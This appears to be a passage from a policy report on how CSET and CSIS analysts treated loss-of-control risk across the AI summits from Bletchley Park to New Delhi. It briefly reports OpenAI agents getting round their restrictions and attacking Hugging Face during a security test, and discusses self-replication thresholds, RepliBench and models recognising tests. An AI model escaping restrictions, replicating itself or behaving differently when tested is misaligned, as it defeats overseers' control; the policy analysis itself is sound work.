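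The weakness of this sequence is that a registry does not stop anything. Officials could learn from it that a developer was training a model with worrying abilities, but they would need other powers to intervene, and Toner and Fist left those for later, "if warranted". A registry also can't contain what the developer doesn't know. In 2026, OpenAI learned of some of its agents' misbehavior two or three months after it happened, and a duty to report would not have informed the government any sooner. To find out earlier, a government would have to require monitoring as well. Incident sharing and whistleblower protection, both of which Toner and Fist thought worth investigating, would help once somebody inside the company had noticed.

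Toner and Fist also warned that rules for frontier AI would address "only a small fraction" of the policy problems AI creates. Algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly do not come from the most advanced systems, so a government that regulated only those systems would neglect these problems. In the same passage, they also called frontier risks important and "deserving of regulatory attention", so they did not treat loss of control as a distraction.

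At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, Toner had explained how the different rules could fit together. She said existing agencies should handle AI in their own fields, such as the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft, and governments should then ask what would "fall through the gaps". Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, had just named autonomy and AI's ability to improve its own code as capabilities that no existing legal regime covered, and Toner agreed that there would be gaps.

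### Ties to the developers

Both texts relied on help from companies that the proposed rules would cover. At the end of the post, Toner disclosed an unpaid seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Toner and Fist also stated that Microsoft and OpenAI staff had been technical contributors to the workshops. Google DeepMind co-hosted the roundtable, and its researcher Matthew Botvinick supplied the list of five ways developers were extending their models. Google DeepMind's *AI Policy Discovery* describes a series of nine such events in 2023, which the company designed with outside organizations and hoped would help policymakers shape regulation.

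The companies had a good reason to be there, since they knew best what was coming, but they also had an interest in the outcome. Lower liability for disclosure and a delay to compulsory tests and licenses would suit developers more than a registry, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Toner and Fist warned of regulatory capture, in which powerful companies bend the rules in their own favor. Toner's seat on OpenAI's board was unpaid, so she had no salary to protect, though it may have brought some loyalty to the company or simply a closer view of it. None of this shows that a company changed a recommendation, but the two texts are not independent of each other, because Toner worked on both and Microsoft staff contributed to both.

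### Reporting and testing at Bletchley Park

The governments at Bletchley Park nearly reversed Toner and Fist's order. They gave most attention to testing, which they kept voluntary, and left reporting to the companies' discretion. In their declaration, they "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Preventing loss of control was thus one stated purpose of openness, but developers had no duty to be open.

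| Measure | Toner and Fist | Governments at Bletchley Park |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to government | Ready to become law | Encouraged, with no duty |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Report existing tests first, require tests later | Voluntary tests with governments, before and after release |
| Government expertise | Grows out of a registry | New UK institute, with further investment planned |
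| Licenses to train models | Hard to introduce in 2023 | None |

The two approaches are compatible. Voluntary testing could supply the methods that Toner and Fist found missing, and the UK planned to have its institute's tests ready for the next generation of models. The United States had already gone further than the summit on reporting. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government when they trained one and to share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The newsletter's editors noted that the threshold, 10^26 computing operations, was thought to be more than had been used to train any existing model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

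The summit tied its tests to a model's release, whereas a registry would also have covered planned models and those a company used only internally. This matters for loss of control because a model can escape its restrictions before its developer releases it. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a security test, Toner argued in Fortune, according to CSET, that oversight must also cover the advanced systems companies use internally.

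## The Seoul summit: safety institutes as the measure of success

Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson judged the Seoul summit by whether it would help governments examine advanced AI for themselves. In their CSIS commentary of 23 May 2024, the day after the summit closed, they concluded that it had kept up the momentum of Bletchley Park, citing the growing number of AI safety institutes and an agreement to link them. They did not mention loss of control, although ministers had described it the day before.

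### Institutes as evidence of progress

Allen and Adamson judged Bletchley Park by the same standard. They called the declaration the summit's most significant diplomatic outcome, but thought the new institutes and the scientific panel were more tangible because these would build "substantive government capacity for AI safety". An institute goes further than a declaration of intent because it gives a government staff who can test a model and tell ministers what it does.

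Allen and Adamson found "at least two substantive outcomes" from the Seoul summit. First, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced safety institutes, following the United States and the United Kingdom, and the European Union had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job. Allen and Adamson expected governments' capacity to "increase dramatically" as a result. Second, ten countries and the EU agreed in a statement of intent to cooperate through a network. Allen and Adamson thought Seoul had given international scale to the idea of a safety institute, which Bletchley Park had established. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also described institutes spreading from country to country, which people were calling the "Bletchley effect".

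The agreement committed the signatories to less than this suggests. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They set no date or budget, and they listed forms of cooperation, such as exchanging tests and monitoring safety incidents, only as steps that "may" follow. Allen and Adamson list five of the ten countries as having an institute or plans for one, but they leave out Singapore, which already had one.

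The number of institutes is also a poor measure of capacity, because some are much bigger than others. Allen and Adamson reported in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (October 2024) that most institutes had annual budgets of around $10 million, while the British institute had about £50 million ($65 million). The more established institutes employed roughly 20 to 30 people. Kenya and Australia had joined the network by then, but neither had said clearly whether it would set up an institute.

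Skeptics had predicted that Seoul would be a diminished successor to Bletchley Park. One complaint was that adding "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda had diluted the focus on safety that had set Bletchley apart from many other diplomatic meetings on AI. Allen and Adamson wrote that this criticism "has some merit". They also conceded that attendance and press coverage were down, but thought this normal for a "mini summit". Others took the low turnout more seriously. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, quoted in Semafor, thought it suggested that the movement toward a global agreement on AI was "faltering". A researcher at the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, noted in *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024) that companies had sent legal representatives instead of chief executives.

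Allen and Adamson replied that a summit could be important without causing the same sensation as the first one, and pointed to the institutes. This is a good answer to the charge that Seoul was irrelevant, but it doesn't address the charge that the wider agenda diluted the focus on safety, because governments can open institutes at home while devoting less of each summit to safety. To test that second charge, Allen and Adamson would have had to look at what ministers and companies had agreed about the risks.

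### What companies and ministers had promised

Allen and Adamson discussed only the statement of intent, one of the four texts that came out of Seoul. Their account of the summit describes companies as guests who presented their safety measures to the leaders, and it does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

Sixteen companies made these commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and China's Zhipu. AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws and policies, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose those thresholds, and monitor how close its models came to them. It would also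 decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies were to publish all this in safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

For loss of control, a company might decide that a model crosses a threshold if it can copy itself to outside computers during a test. The company would then have to show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, or stop. This promise also applies to a model's development, whereas governments and companies at Bletchley Park had discussed testing tied to a model's release.

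However, the commitments did not require a company to choose such a threshold. They were voluntary, and each company set its own limits and judged whether it had kept to them. The text refers to "foreseeable use and misuse" but does not define "severe" or mention loss of control. When the UK government announced the commitments, its example of a risk to measure was misuse by "bad actors". A company could have written thresholds only for weapons and cyberattacks and still claimed to have met the commitments. Some companies did less than that. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organization that tests AI models, IBM summarized its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.

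The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), by contrast, counted evasion of human oversight among the severe risks. It also called for more empirical data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning those that can carry out tasks with little supervision, and for developers to build in ways for people to oversee them. The companies had promised to decide how much of this risk was too much. Neither text was binding, but together they were probably the closest the summits came to a rule for when to stop building a system that people might not be able to control.

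Allen and Adamson wrote quickly and had little room for Seoul, because two of their five questions were about Bletchley Park. But the passage on oversight was not hard to find. The Associated Press report *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (The Star, 2024) opened with the dangers of AI, "including its ability to dodge human control". The UK government, as co-host, put the plan for shared thresholds at the top of its closing announcement, though it used weapons as the example. Besides the written commentary, CSIS discussed the summit's outcomes for about seven and a half minutes in the podcast episode *AI Seoul Summit, U.S.-China AI Safety Readout, and the Zhousidun Dataset*.

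### Whether the institutes would test for loss of control

An analyst who wants stronger institutes may be helping to prevent loss of control without mentioning it. The UK government had listed loss of control among its institute's subjects. In April 2024, the US Department of Commerce announced Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, as head of AI safety at the American institute. Just before the summit, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked governments to appoint a coordinator for the institutes' joint work (Bello, 2024, *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*). People who worried a great deal about loss of control were therefore asking for much the same thing that Allen and Adamson praised.

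An institute can test only for dangers that its government gives it the money, staff and access to study. Allen and Adamson's October paper for CSIS better shows which dangers they had in mind. They wrote that the risks "can range from deepfakes to the use of AI for bioterrorism", both examples of misuse. Their description of technical research comes closer to loss of control, since it includes finding out why a model behaves as it does and designing it to produce the results people intended. But none of their nine recommendations was aimed at systems that escape correction. In one, they suggested that the network might list the specific risks it would test for, but they did not propose including the evasion of human oversight, an obvious entry because the ministers had mentioned it.

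They did write about the ability to stop AI, comparing AI safety to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster because they know they can slow down. The comparison works as an argument for adoption, but it assumes that the brakes don't fail, as they would if people lost control of AI.

They also hoped that institutes could do for AI what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does for American cars. The agency runs crash tests and awards up to five stars, and manufacturers advertise the results. Similarly, a developer could tell customers that its model had passed an institute's tests. This approach would suit faults that show up reliably in a laboratory. But a model with "situational awareness" might recognize that it is being tested, which a car can't do.

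In the same paper, Allen and Adamson recommended using the summits to shift the rhetoric around AI safety from "doom and gloom" to trust, adoption and innovation, which they called "a far more politically salient message". This advice about presentation comes close to treating severe risks as a matter of diplomacy, because they chose the message for its appeal to governments, but they did not claim that attention to loss of control had displaced something more important. Microsoft, which supported the paper financially, had signed the Seoul commitments and was one of the companies asking Congress to authorize the American institute. A message about adoption suits a company that sells AI, though Allen had his own reasons to favor it, since the center he directed also worked on adoption.

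Other researchers connected the institutes to the companies' promises. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that the network work toward consensus on some safety practices, and suggested the companies' safety frameworks in particular. Given that link, arguing for stronger institutes also means arguing for outside scrutiny of the thresholds, and so of a company's decision to stop or carry on.

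The network first worked on subjects other than loss of control. At its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Members had also jointly tested a model in several languages. The British institute did take up loss of control. In April 2025, its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to replicate autonomously. Allen and Adamson's confidence in institutes was thus compatible with work on loss of control, but that work depended on choices they had not asked governments to make.

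### France's agenda and the institutes' new names

Allen and Adamson ended their commentary by forecasting that other subjects would probably overshadow safety at the next summit, in Paris. Their evidence was that French officials had told CSIS safety would be "only one of five topics", and that President Emmanuel Macron had spoken of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. Allen and Adamson inferred that France might reduce safety to part of the discussion on governance.

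The Paris statement confirmed Allen and Adamson's forecast nine months later. The forecast would have been more useful if they had told readers about the ministers' work on risk thresholds, which a host with other priorities could easily drop. Readers would then have known to watch for it. In October, Allen and Adamson treated the change of emphasis partly as an opportunity, arguing that it might make the summits an even better place to promote their message about trust and adoption.

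The institutes outlasted the summits' focus on safety, but the best known dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and emphasized weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose priorities included national security risks and support for industry. The network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China, which was outside the network, formed a counterpart called CnAISDA, whose origins the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s.

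An institute can change its name and still study loss of control, as the British one did with RepliBench. The American institute has been less stable. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed its leaders nine months before the president they served left office (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). By July 2026, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had also stepped down, and the head of its parent agency was running it temporarily. In May 2026, President Trump delayed an executive order that was expected to encourage developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review before release. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) from the consultancy FGS Global quotes his worry that the order might "get in the way" of the American lead over China. Allen and Adamson were right that more governments would set up bodies to test AI, but they said less about how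 far that capacity would depend on each new government's priorities.

### CSET and the Seoul summit

CSET's newsletters of May and June 2024 contain nothing about the Seoul summit. The May issue came out five days before the summit opened and covered another meeting on AI risk, the talks between American and Chinese officials in Geneva. The June issue, published about three weeks after the summit, covered propaganda made with AI, new methods for looking inside language models, and a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to give reasonable assurances that their largest models were unlikely to cause critical harm (CSET, 2024). The newsletter had given Bletchley Park more attention. Friedland's *policy.ai*, the newsletter's archive, lists the British summit in the subtitle of a 2023 issue.

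The press comments that CSET listed for April and May do not include any on Seoul either. The closest is from 6 June, when CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, contributed to a *TIME* profile of Raimondo, who had announced the network of institutes as the summit began. CSET's notice of the profile, *How Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Became America’s Point Woman on AI* (2024), does not mention the summit. Before the summit, McFaul had argued in *Pathways for U.S.-ROK Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* that the United States and South Korea could lead in setting global norms for AI. These sources cover two of the year's eleven newsletters and the comments that CSET chose to list, so its staff may have discussed the summit at events or on social media.

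The silence is poor evidence that CSET had lost interest in frontier AI. SB 1047 would have created legal duties, while the Seoul commitments were voluntary, and that difference alone could explain the editors' choice. CSET was also funding some of the capacity that Allen and Adamson wanted governments to have. According to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), OpenMined, a nonprofit CSET funded, arranged a test between Anthropic and the UK government, using software that lets outsiders examine a company's model without exposing its secrets.

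## CSIS on Paris: how safety left the official agenda

Allen and Adamson had expected other subjects to overshadow safety in Paris. Laura Caroli's CSIS commentary, published after the February 2025 summit, describes how that happened. Caroli mentions loss of human control once, as a subject people discussed at events around the summit while the leaders talked about investment. Unlike the earlier CSIS authors, Caroli faults the leaders for neglecting risk, but does not propose a remedy.

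### A larger summit with a different purpose

Caroli noticed the change first in the name. Britain had held a "Safety Summit", while France held an "Action Summit", which Caroli took to mean getting AI into use. President Macron wanted to convey optimism, so the main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. By Caroli's count, Paris had more than ten times as many participants as Bletchley Park, which made agreement harder but helped a host looking for investors. Caroli wrote that Macron "clearly used the summit" to present France as Europe's leader in AI.

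This reading attributes the neglect of risk to diplomacy, specifically to what France wanted from its guests. Laurent Bili, the French ambassador to the United States, later gave a similar account in a January 2026 conversation at CSIS, published as The AI Policy Podcast's *The Indian and French Ambassadors to the US on Global AI Summits* (2026). Bili said the first goal in Paris had been to change the global narrative and be less defensive about safety. He also said the €109 billion France had announced consisted of promises of private investment.

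The number of countries involved does not by itself explain why the Paris statement contained so little about risk. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, told Euronews that a text drafted by so many countries is often weak (Davies, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). But at Seoul, the ministers' statement had more signatories than the other text and was also more specific about control, which shows that more than two dozen governments could agree on a description of the danger when the hosts wanted one.

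Caroli wrote that the concept of safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents, which is slightly too strong, since the Paris signatories did call for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy". Caroli was more precise about Macron's speech, noting that he presented the European model of AI as one that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. He did not mention fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness as part of that model, although the European Commission had built its policy on them since 2020.

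### Loss of control at the side events

About 100 side events took place around the summit over roughly ten days. Caroli felt that researchers, campaigners, standards bodies and safety institutes seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Some events covered new risks from frontier AI, "with a particular focus on loss of human control". Yoshua Bengio, whose team had published the first International AI Safety Report a week earlier, was "omnipresent" at them.

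Caroli wrote that many civil-society organizations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley Park were extremely disappointed by Paris. The explanation, "This is the main reason", could refer to the concern about loss of control or to the gap between the side events and the official program. On either reading, Caroli thought these organizations had wanted the leaders to take up the topics discussed at the side events.

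The reactions Davies collected in Paris only partly support this. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wanted the next summit to ensure "secure, controllable, and beneficial AI". David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, was more concerned about harms that AI already causes and about unequal access to computing power. Galissaire complained that the signatories had promised only to keep talking about fundamental rights. But Caroli's claim covers only organizations that had welcomed Bletchley Park, and these probably cared more than most about frontier AI.

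Caroli mostly wrote about risk by reporting what other people did or said. Some of these reports are better supported than others, and the strongest statement about the danger has the least support.

| Statement in Caroli's commentary | Basis given |
|---|---|
| The UK found the declaration impractical and weak on national security | A UK spokesperson, quoted by the *Financial Times* |
| The US disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment | "Reportedly", with no named source |
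| Some European officials might ask for no more summits | The officials told CSIS |
| Some side events focused on loss of human control | None, and no event named |
| Many companies had complied with their Seoul commitments | None, and no company named |
| Frontier AI had become more capable, the risks had grown, and so had "the need for guardrails" | None |

In the last statement, Caroli seems to agree with the disappointed campaigners described in the sentences before and after it. Caroli may have meant only to convey their opinion, but did not attribute the statement to anyone, and went on to write that the leaders "instead" preferred to talk about action and optimism.

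The claim about capabilities was easy to support. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the summit, pointed to "astonishing" results over the previous three months on tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security institute. Greater capability does not necessarily mean greater risk, because developers might improve their safeguards as fast as their models. Caroli did not say which abilities had grown or whether they made misuse or loss of control more likely. OpenAI's incidents of 2026, in which agents got round their restrictions, have since supported the claim better than Caroli did.

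A serious treatment names the risk, judges what leaders have done about it, and draws a consequence for policy. Caroli did the first two but not the third, leaving unspecified whether "guardrails" meant tests, laws, company rules or a way to shut a model down. The commentary still comes closer to that standard than the CSIS texts on Bletchley Park and Seoul, even though the Paris hosts had given Caroli less reason to raise the subject.

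### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign

Caroli emphasized that Britain and the United States refused to sign for very different reasons. The British spokesperson said the declaration lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly thought it contained too much about multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The French could hardly have satisfied both governments by changing a few words, since Britain wanted more substance on governance and the United States wanted less.

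Britain's stated reason for refusing, "national security", is vague and might include loss of control. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But the government emphasized misuse when it renamed its safety institute a few days later, so the refusal is hard to read as a protest about loss of control.

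The American reason for refusing to sign is less certain, and Davies wrote that the United States had not specified it exactly. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a piece published by RUSI, added a detail that Caroli did not mention: *The Times* of London reported on the first day that Washington had stipulated that the statement should not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, the statement omitted existential risk partly as a concession to the United States, which then refused to sign anyway. The French had kept AI's energy use in the text, which may help to explain why the concession was not enough. But Pouget had observed the previous July that France had its own reasons to play down existential risk, so American pressure may have made little difference to that omission.

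### What Vance said about safety

Vice President JD Vance represented the United States in Paris. Caroli presented his speech there as both an offer to work with other countries on American terms and an attack on European regulation. The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) supports this reading. Vance's main points were that American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. He also criticized the Digital Services Act for its content takedown rules and the EU's data protection law for the costs it imposes on small firms.

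Caroli quotes Vance on regimes that "weaponize AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda". In the transcript, Vance makes the same accusations, but in different words and in two separate passages.

A more important difference is that Caroli left out what Vance said about safety. Near the start, Vance told the audience "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" and offered to talk about opportunity instead. He later said "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He thought countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. This is the plainest form of the distraction reading, because Vance contrasted concern about safety with work he considered more useful for governments to do.

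Vance also argued that calls for safety rules deserve distrust because they often come from companies that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whether a rule would help the public or the company asking for it. The question is reasonable because a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor. But a rule can both protect an incumbent and reduce a real danger. Toner and Fist had a similar worry and still wanted a registry of large models.

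Caroli wrote that the Trump administration agreed with Macron's shift away from "rights and risks". This fairly summarizes Vance's position, but without the quotations, a reader of the commentary would not know how openly he dismissed the subject of the first summit. Caroli did not endorse the dismissal, and the passage on guardrails suggests that Caroli disagreed with it.

### The companies' safety frameworks

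Caroli reported that many of the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul had complied with them, but none presented its safety framework at the Paris summit. They used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's account in RUSI adds that participating organizations hastily arranged presentations of company frameworks, held in hotels around Paris. Both accounts can be true, but Caroli's wording implies that the companies preferred to advertise, while Ó hÉigeartaigh blamed a program that had no room for discussions of risk. The companies had promised at Seoul to publish frameworks, not to present them to ministers, so they broke no promise, but they lost a chance to have governments question them about their limits. Caroli did not discuss whether any framework set a threshold for loss of control.

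Caroli also did not mention what happened to the Seoul ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds, though it would have been good evidence that safety had left the official agenda. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, said that Seoul had produced commitments to develop thresholds and tests, and complained that the organizers in Paris "ignored them entirely".

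### Harsher critics and earlier advice

Caroli concluded that discussion of AI safety had continued "much more in the background", among very motivated people. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote more bluntly that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participants discussed the International AI Safety Report in a back room, and even present-day harms received little attention. Transformer attributed the tone to Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron and dismissed existential risk as "science fiction". Transformer had leaked the declaration the week before, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The organizers did not change the leaked text in response to this criticism.

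The writers differ in tone partly because they had hoped for different things. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that he was among those who had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing, and that the safety community had expected the French to respect the work begun at Bletchley Park. Caroli was writing a guide for policymakers in which risk was one subject among several.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that the most direct way to lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, is a race in which the leading countries neglect safety to stay ahead. Caroli had observed that AI was becoming "a source of geopolitical competition instead of a reason for international cooperation", but did not connect this with loss of control. On Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, governments focused on competition cannot dismiss loss of control as a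 distraction, because competition makes it more likely.

Although he criticized the summit, he advised against trying to revive Bletchley Park's goals at the next one, in India. He expected that a meeting covering extreme risks, faster adoption and social inclusion would set supporters of each goal against one another and produce watered-down results. He wanted separate talks on the most advanced models, beginning with joint testing by British and American institutes and later including other countries. He thought the United States might accept this more readily, since narrow rules would burden fewer companies. A country on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, such as Singapore, could help them reach a common understanding of the risks.

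In September 2024, before the summit, the French asked outside experts for comments, and four researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) replied. *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris* (Depp, Egan and colleagues, 2024) recommended more work on testing and an agreement on the amount of computing power above which a model should face closer scrutiny. It also recommended research into verification, so that governments could check how others trained their models without seeing trade secrets. Countries that cannot check on each other have little reason to accept limits, so verification bears directly on the race that worried Ó hÉigeartaigh. The CNAS proposals would help against loss of control, the danger Caroli named without proposing any measures, although the CNAS summary does not mention it.

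Depp and colleagues also warned the French against "the trap of negotiating a single, consensus statement". They thought diplomats should work on specific actions that others could verify, such as limits on certain uses of AI. The organizers negotiated a single statement anyway, and the two countries that Ó hÉigeartaigh credits with the strongest technical expertise in testing frontier AI refused to sign it.

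### The summits continued

Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits because Paris had produced so few tangible results. They preferred to focus on existing channels, including the UN's Global Digital Compact and a planned international scientific panel. Caroli did not predict that the series would end.

After Paris, India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Delegates from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state attended, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the organizers recorded 600,000 participants, and also reports complaints of corporate capture and of the exclusion of civil society. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss communications office, OFCOM, *Geneva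 AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates and Japan have expressed interest in hosting later ones, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

The officials' preferred alternative, a UN channel, grew at the same time. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the United Nations has established a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) reported in August that it was advancing. Governments have therefore added a UN forum without giving up the summits.

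The New Delhi summit also showed that the United States would sign a declaration if it liked the terms. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) counts 89 signatories, including the United States and China. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American signature as evidence that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI.

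According to The Asia Group, companies also made new promises in New Delhi, to publish anonymous data on how people use AI and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. Fortune (2026) introduced these under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", but they have little to do with severe risks. They include nothing like the stopping rule in the Seoul commitments, so they add no new check on a system that might escape control.

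### CSIS and the New Delhi summit

CSIS followed the Indian summit closely, mostly through events and podcasts. In December 2025 Allen interviewed S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, for *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025). Krishnan said of the summit, "We have tried to move away from the emphasis on safety", and wanted it to focus on what AI could do for human development. Allen replied that they would come to the summit shortly, and asked about the obstacles to AI adoption in India. Allen later asked about the summit's goals, guests and results, but never about what would become of the work on safety.

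This omission is more revealing than the one in Allen and Adamson's piece on Seoul, where they had little space and no official to question. In this interview, the host had volunteered that safety was losing its place, and Allen could have asked why. But an interview meant to introduce a summit is a friendly format, and Allen said at the end that he shared Krishnan's optimism. CSIS was also connected to the event through the Wadhwani Foundation, one of its largest donors, which Krishnan said was helping with preparatory events.

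The conference at which Bili spoke was an official preparatory event. CSIS's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists panels on the Paris and New Delhi summits, on AI governance and on innovation in India. No panel was about loss of control, though speakers may have raised it in the governance discussion. CSIS's *India's AI Impact Summit* lists ten publications and events from the months before the summit. The one whose title sounds closest to loss of control, *Avoiding Catastrophe*, is about privacy when governments and aid groups use AI in disaster management.

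On the summit's last scheduled day, Allen and McCullough, in *Live from New Delhi*, discussed India's goals, the investments announced and the speeches by officials and AI executives. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, told Eastern Eye that the summit had brought more countries into a conversation that a few had led before. In April, the organizers of a CSIS development conference described the summit in CSIS's *Outcomes from the India AI Summit* (2026) as "moving beyond questions of safety and governance", which is close to how Krishnan had described India's aim. None of these descriptions mentions loss of control. At the summit, however, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, warned that governments were least prepared for systems that could surpass human control, according to New Kerala's *India's Crucial Role in Uniting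 World on AI Governance, Says Global Expert*.

CSIS still gave some attention to the risks of frontier AI. Shortly before the summit, Allen devoted an episode of The AI Policy Podcast to the second International AI Safety Report. His guests were Stephen Clare, the report's lead writer, and Stephen Casper, who wrote its section on technical safeguards. They discussed the capabilities of advanced models, the risks these models pose and the measures needed to develop them safely. Like the side events in Paris, the episode was separate from the official summit.

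## CSET on Paris: a researcher's warning about loss of control

Colin Shea-Blymyer, the CSET research fellow who attended the Paris summit, told Tom Nagorski of The Cipher Brief that "this threat of replication and loss of control" was "a real concern". This is the most direct statement on the subject in either center's commentary on the three summits. Shea-Blymyer also had relevant technical training. The Cipher Brief's short biography, *Colin Shea-Blymer*, lists safe reinforcement learning, AI ethics and attacks on machine-learning systems among his research subjects.

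The warning takes up a few sentences near the end of the interview. Earlier, Shea-Blymyer argued that the summit had sidelined risk and that the American position made international cooperation harder. He thought this was unnecessary, because safety and innovation can coexist.

### Side events and the incentive to coordinate

Shea-Blymyer described the summit itself as mostly about industry and what AI can do for people. He attended "quite a few official side events" on risk, and inferred from their place on the program how the "tug of war" between risk and opportunity had turned out. Caroli at CSIS and Ó hÉigeartaigh in RUSI gave similar accounts. Shea-Blymyer's account is first-hand, but he, like Caroli, did not name any of the events.

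He said other countries understood that the risks of AI require international coordination, and asked what incentive they had to coordinate when the American vice president was setting those risks aside. He did not explain how one country's attitude would weaken the incentive for the rest. A likely reason is that many leading developers are American, so a government that restrains only its own companies gives something up and gains little safety.

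Vance's speech cannot be the whole explanation. Helen Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, discussed the lack of talks between the United States and China in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. She said governments did not agree on whether superintelligence was possible, whether it might come soon, or whether it would be bad. At the Geneva talks in 2024, months before Vance took office, the Americans sent some of their best AI policy people, while the Chinese sent specialists in handling Americans who "knew almost nothing about AI". Shea-Blymyer's point is stronger for the governments that had agreed at Seoul to work on risk thresholds, since the country with the most advanced companies no longer seemed interested.

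Nagorski suggested that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement "basically for that reason". Shea-Blymyer did not correct him, although Britain had complained that the text did too little on governance and security. The United States did sign at the New Delhi summit a year later, which shows that interest in coordinating had not disappeared, but Brookings saw the agenda there move toward adoption and development, away from the risks Shea-Blymyer had in mind.

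### Reinforcement learning as a case for coexistence

Shea-Blymyer gave a technical example to show that safety and innovation can go together. Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. More recently, they have used reinforcement learning to make models reason in steps and choose the steps most likely to solve a problem. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 this way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same with R1. CSET's newsletter reported that R1 and an earlier DeepSeek model had so alarmed investors that Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent in a day. Shea-Blymyer concluded that some safety techniques "have turned into techniques for just developing capabilities".

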